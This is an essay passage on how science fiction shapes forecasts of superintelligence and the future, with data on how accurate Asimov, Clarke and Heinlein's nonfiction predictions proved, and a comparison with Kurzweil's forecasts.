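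The origin of a belief does affect how much weight to give the people who hold it. If people who grew up on science fiction would predict superintelligence whether or not it was coming, their prediction would be no evidence either way, even if thousands of people who had read the same books agreed. We would have to judge their arguments instead.

The arguments for human-level AI now include the performance of real machines. No such evidence supports the prediction that the universe will wake up. This makes its resemblance to the fiction of Stapledon and Asimov more troubling, since readers may find it plausible mainly because it is familiar.

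Stories are also a biased sample of possible futures, since authors choose events that make good plots. In all 33 Tom Swift Jr. books, Tom finds an idea that works. Few children would read a series in which each invention took him ten years and most failed, as most new drugs do. The bias can also favour pessimism, because plots need danger, and a computer that murders its crew is more exciting than one that works. Stories tend to leave out cost, delay, and inventions that turn out to be only moderately useful.

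Science fiction writers can nevertheless forecast reasonably well when they try. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes a test he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, not because they were known for accuracy. Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and left out their fiction. They marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend suggested it).

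The table covers only unambiguous predictions made at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right, all predictions | Right, technology only | Right, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who foresaw in 1964 that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. Clarke predicted in the same year that people could do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London, though he had also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein did badly. He wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

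These scores are somewhat generous. Arb's ambiguous category includes near misses, and counting the whole category as wrong lowers the overall figures to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil about 48% for his ten-year predictions and 27% for his twenty-year predictions, by the method used in the table. His predictions had fixed dates and were often more specific, so the comparison doesn't show that he is the worse forecaster. But neither the comparison nor Kahn and Wiener's results give any sign that the law of accelerating returns makes forecasts more accurate.

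The test doesn't measure how well their stories predict the future, and Asimov, for one, didn't expect them to. Big Issue reports that he denied having any gift for prophecy and liked to recall his story "Everest", in which he predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain. The story came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

Asimov's robot stories show how much the needs of a plot can affect a prediction. In "Runaround" (1942), two men and a robot try to reopen a mine on Mercury in 2015. But in a serious forecast for 2014, written in 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed even on Mars. He had learned a good deal by then, but he also no longer needed a dangerous setting for a story.
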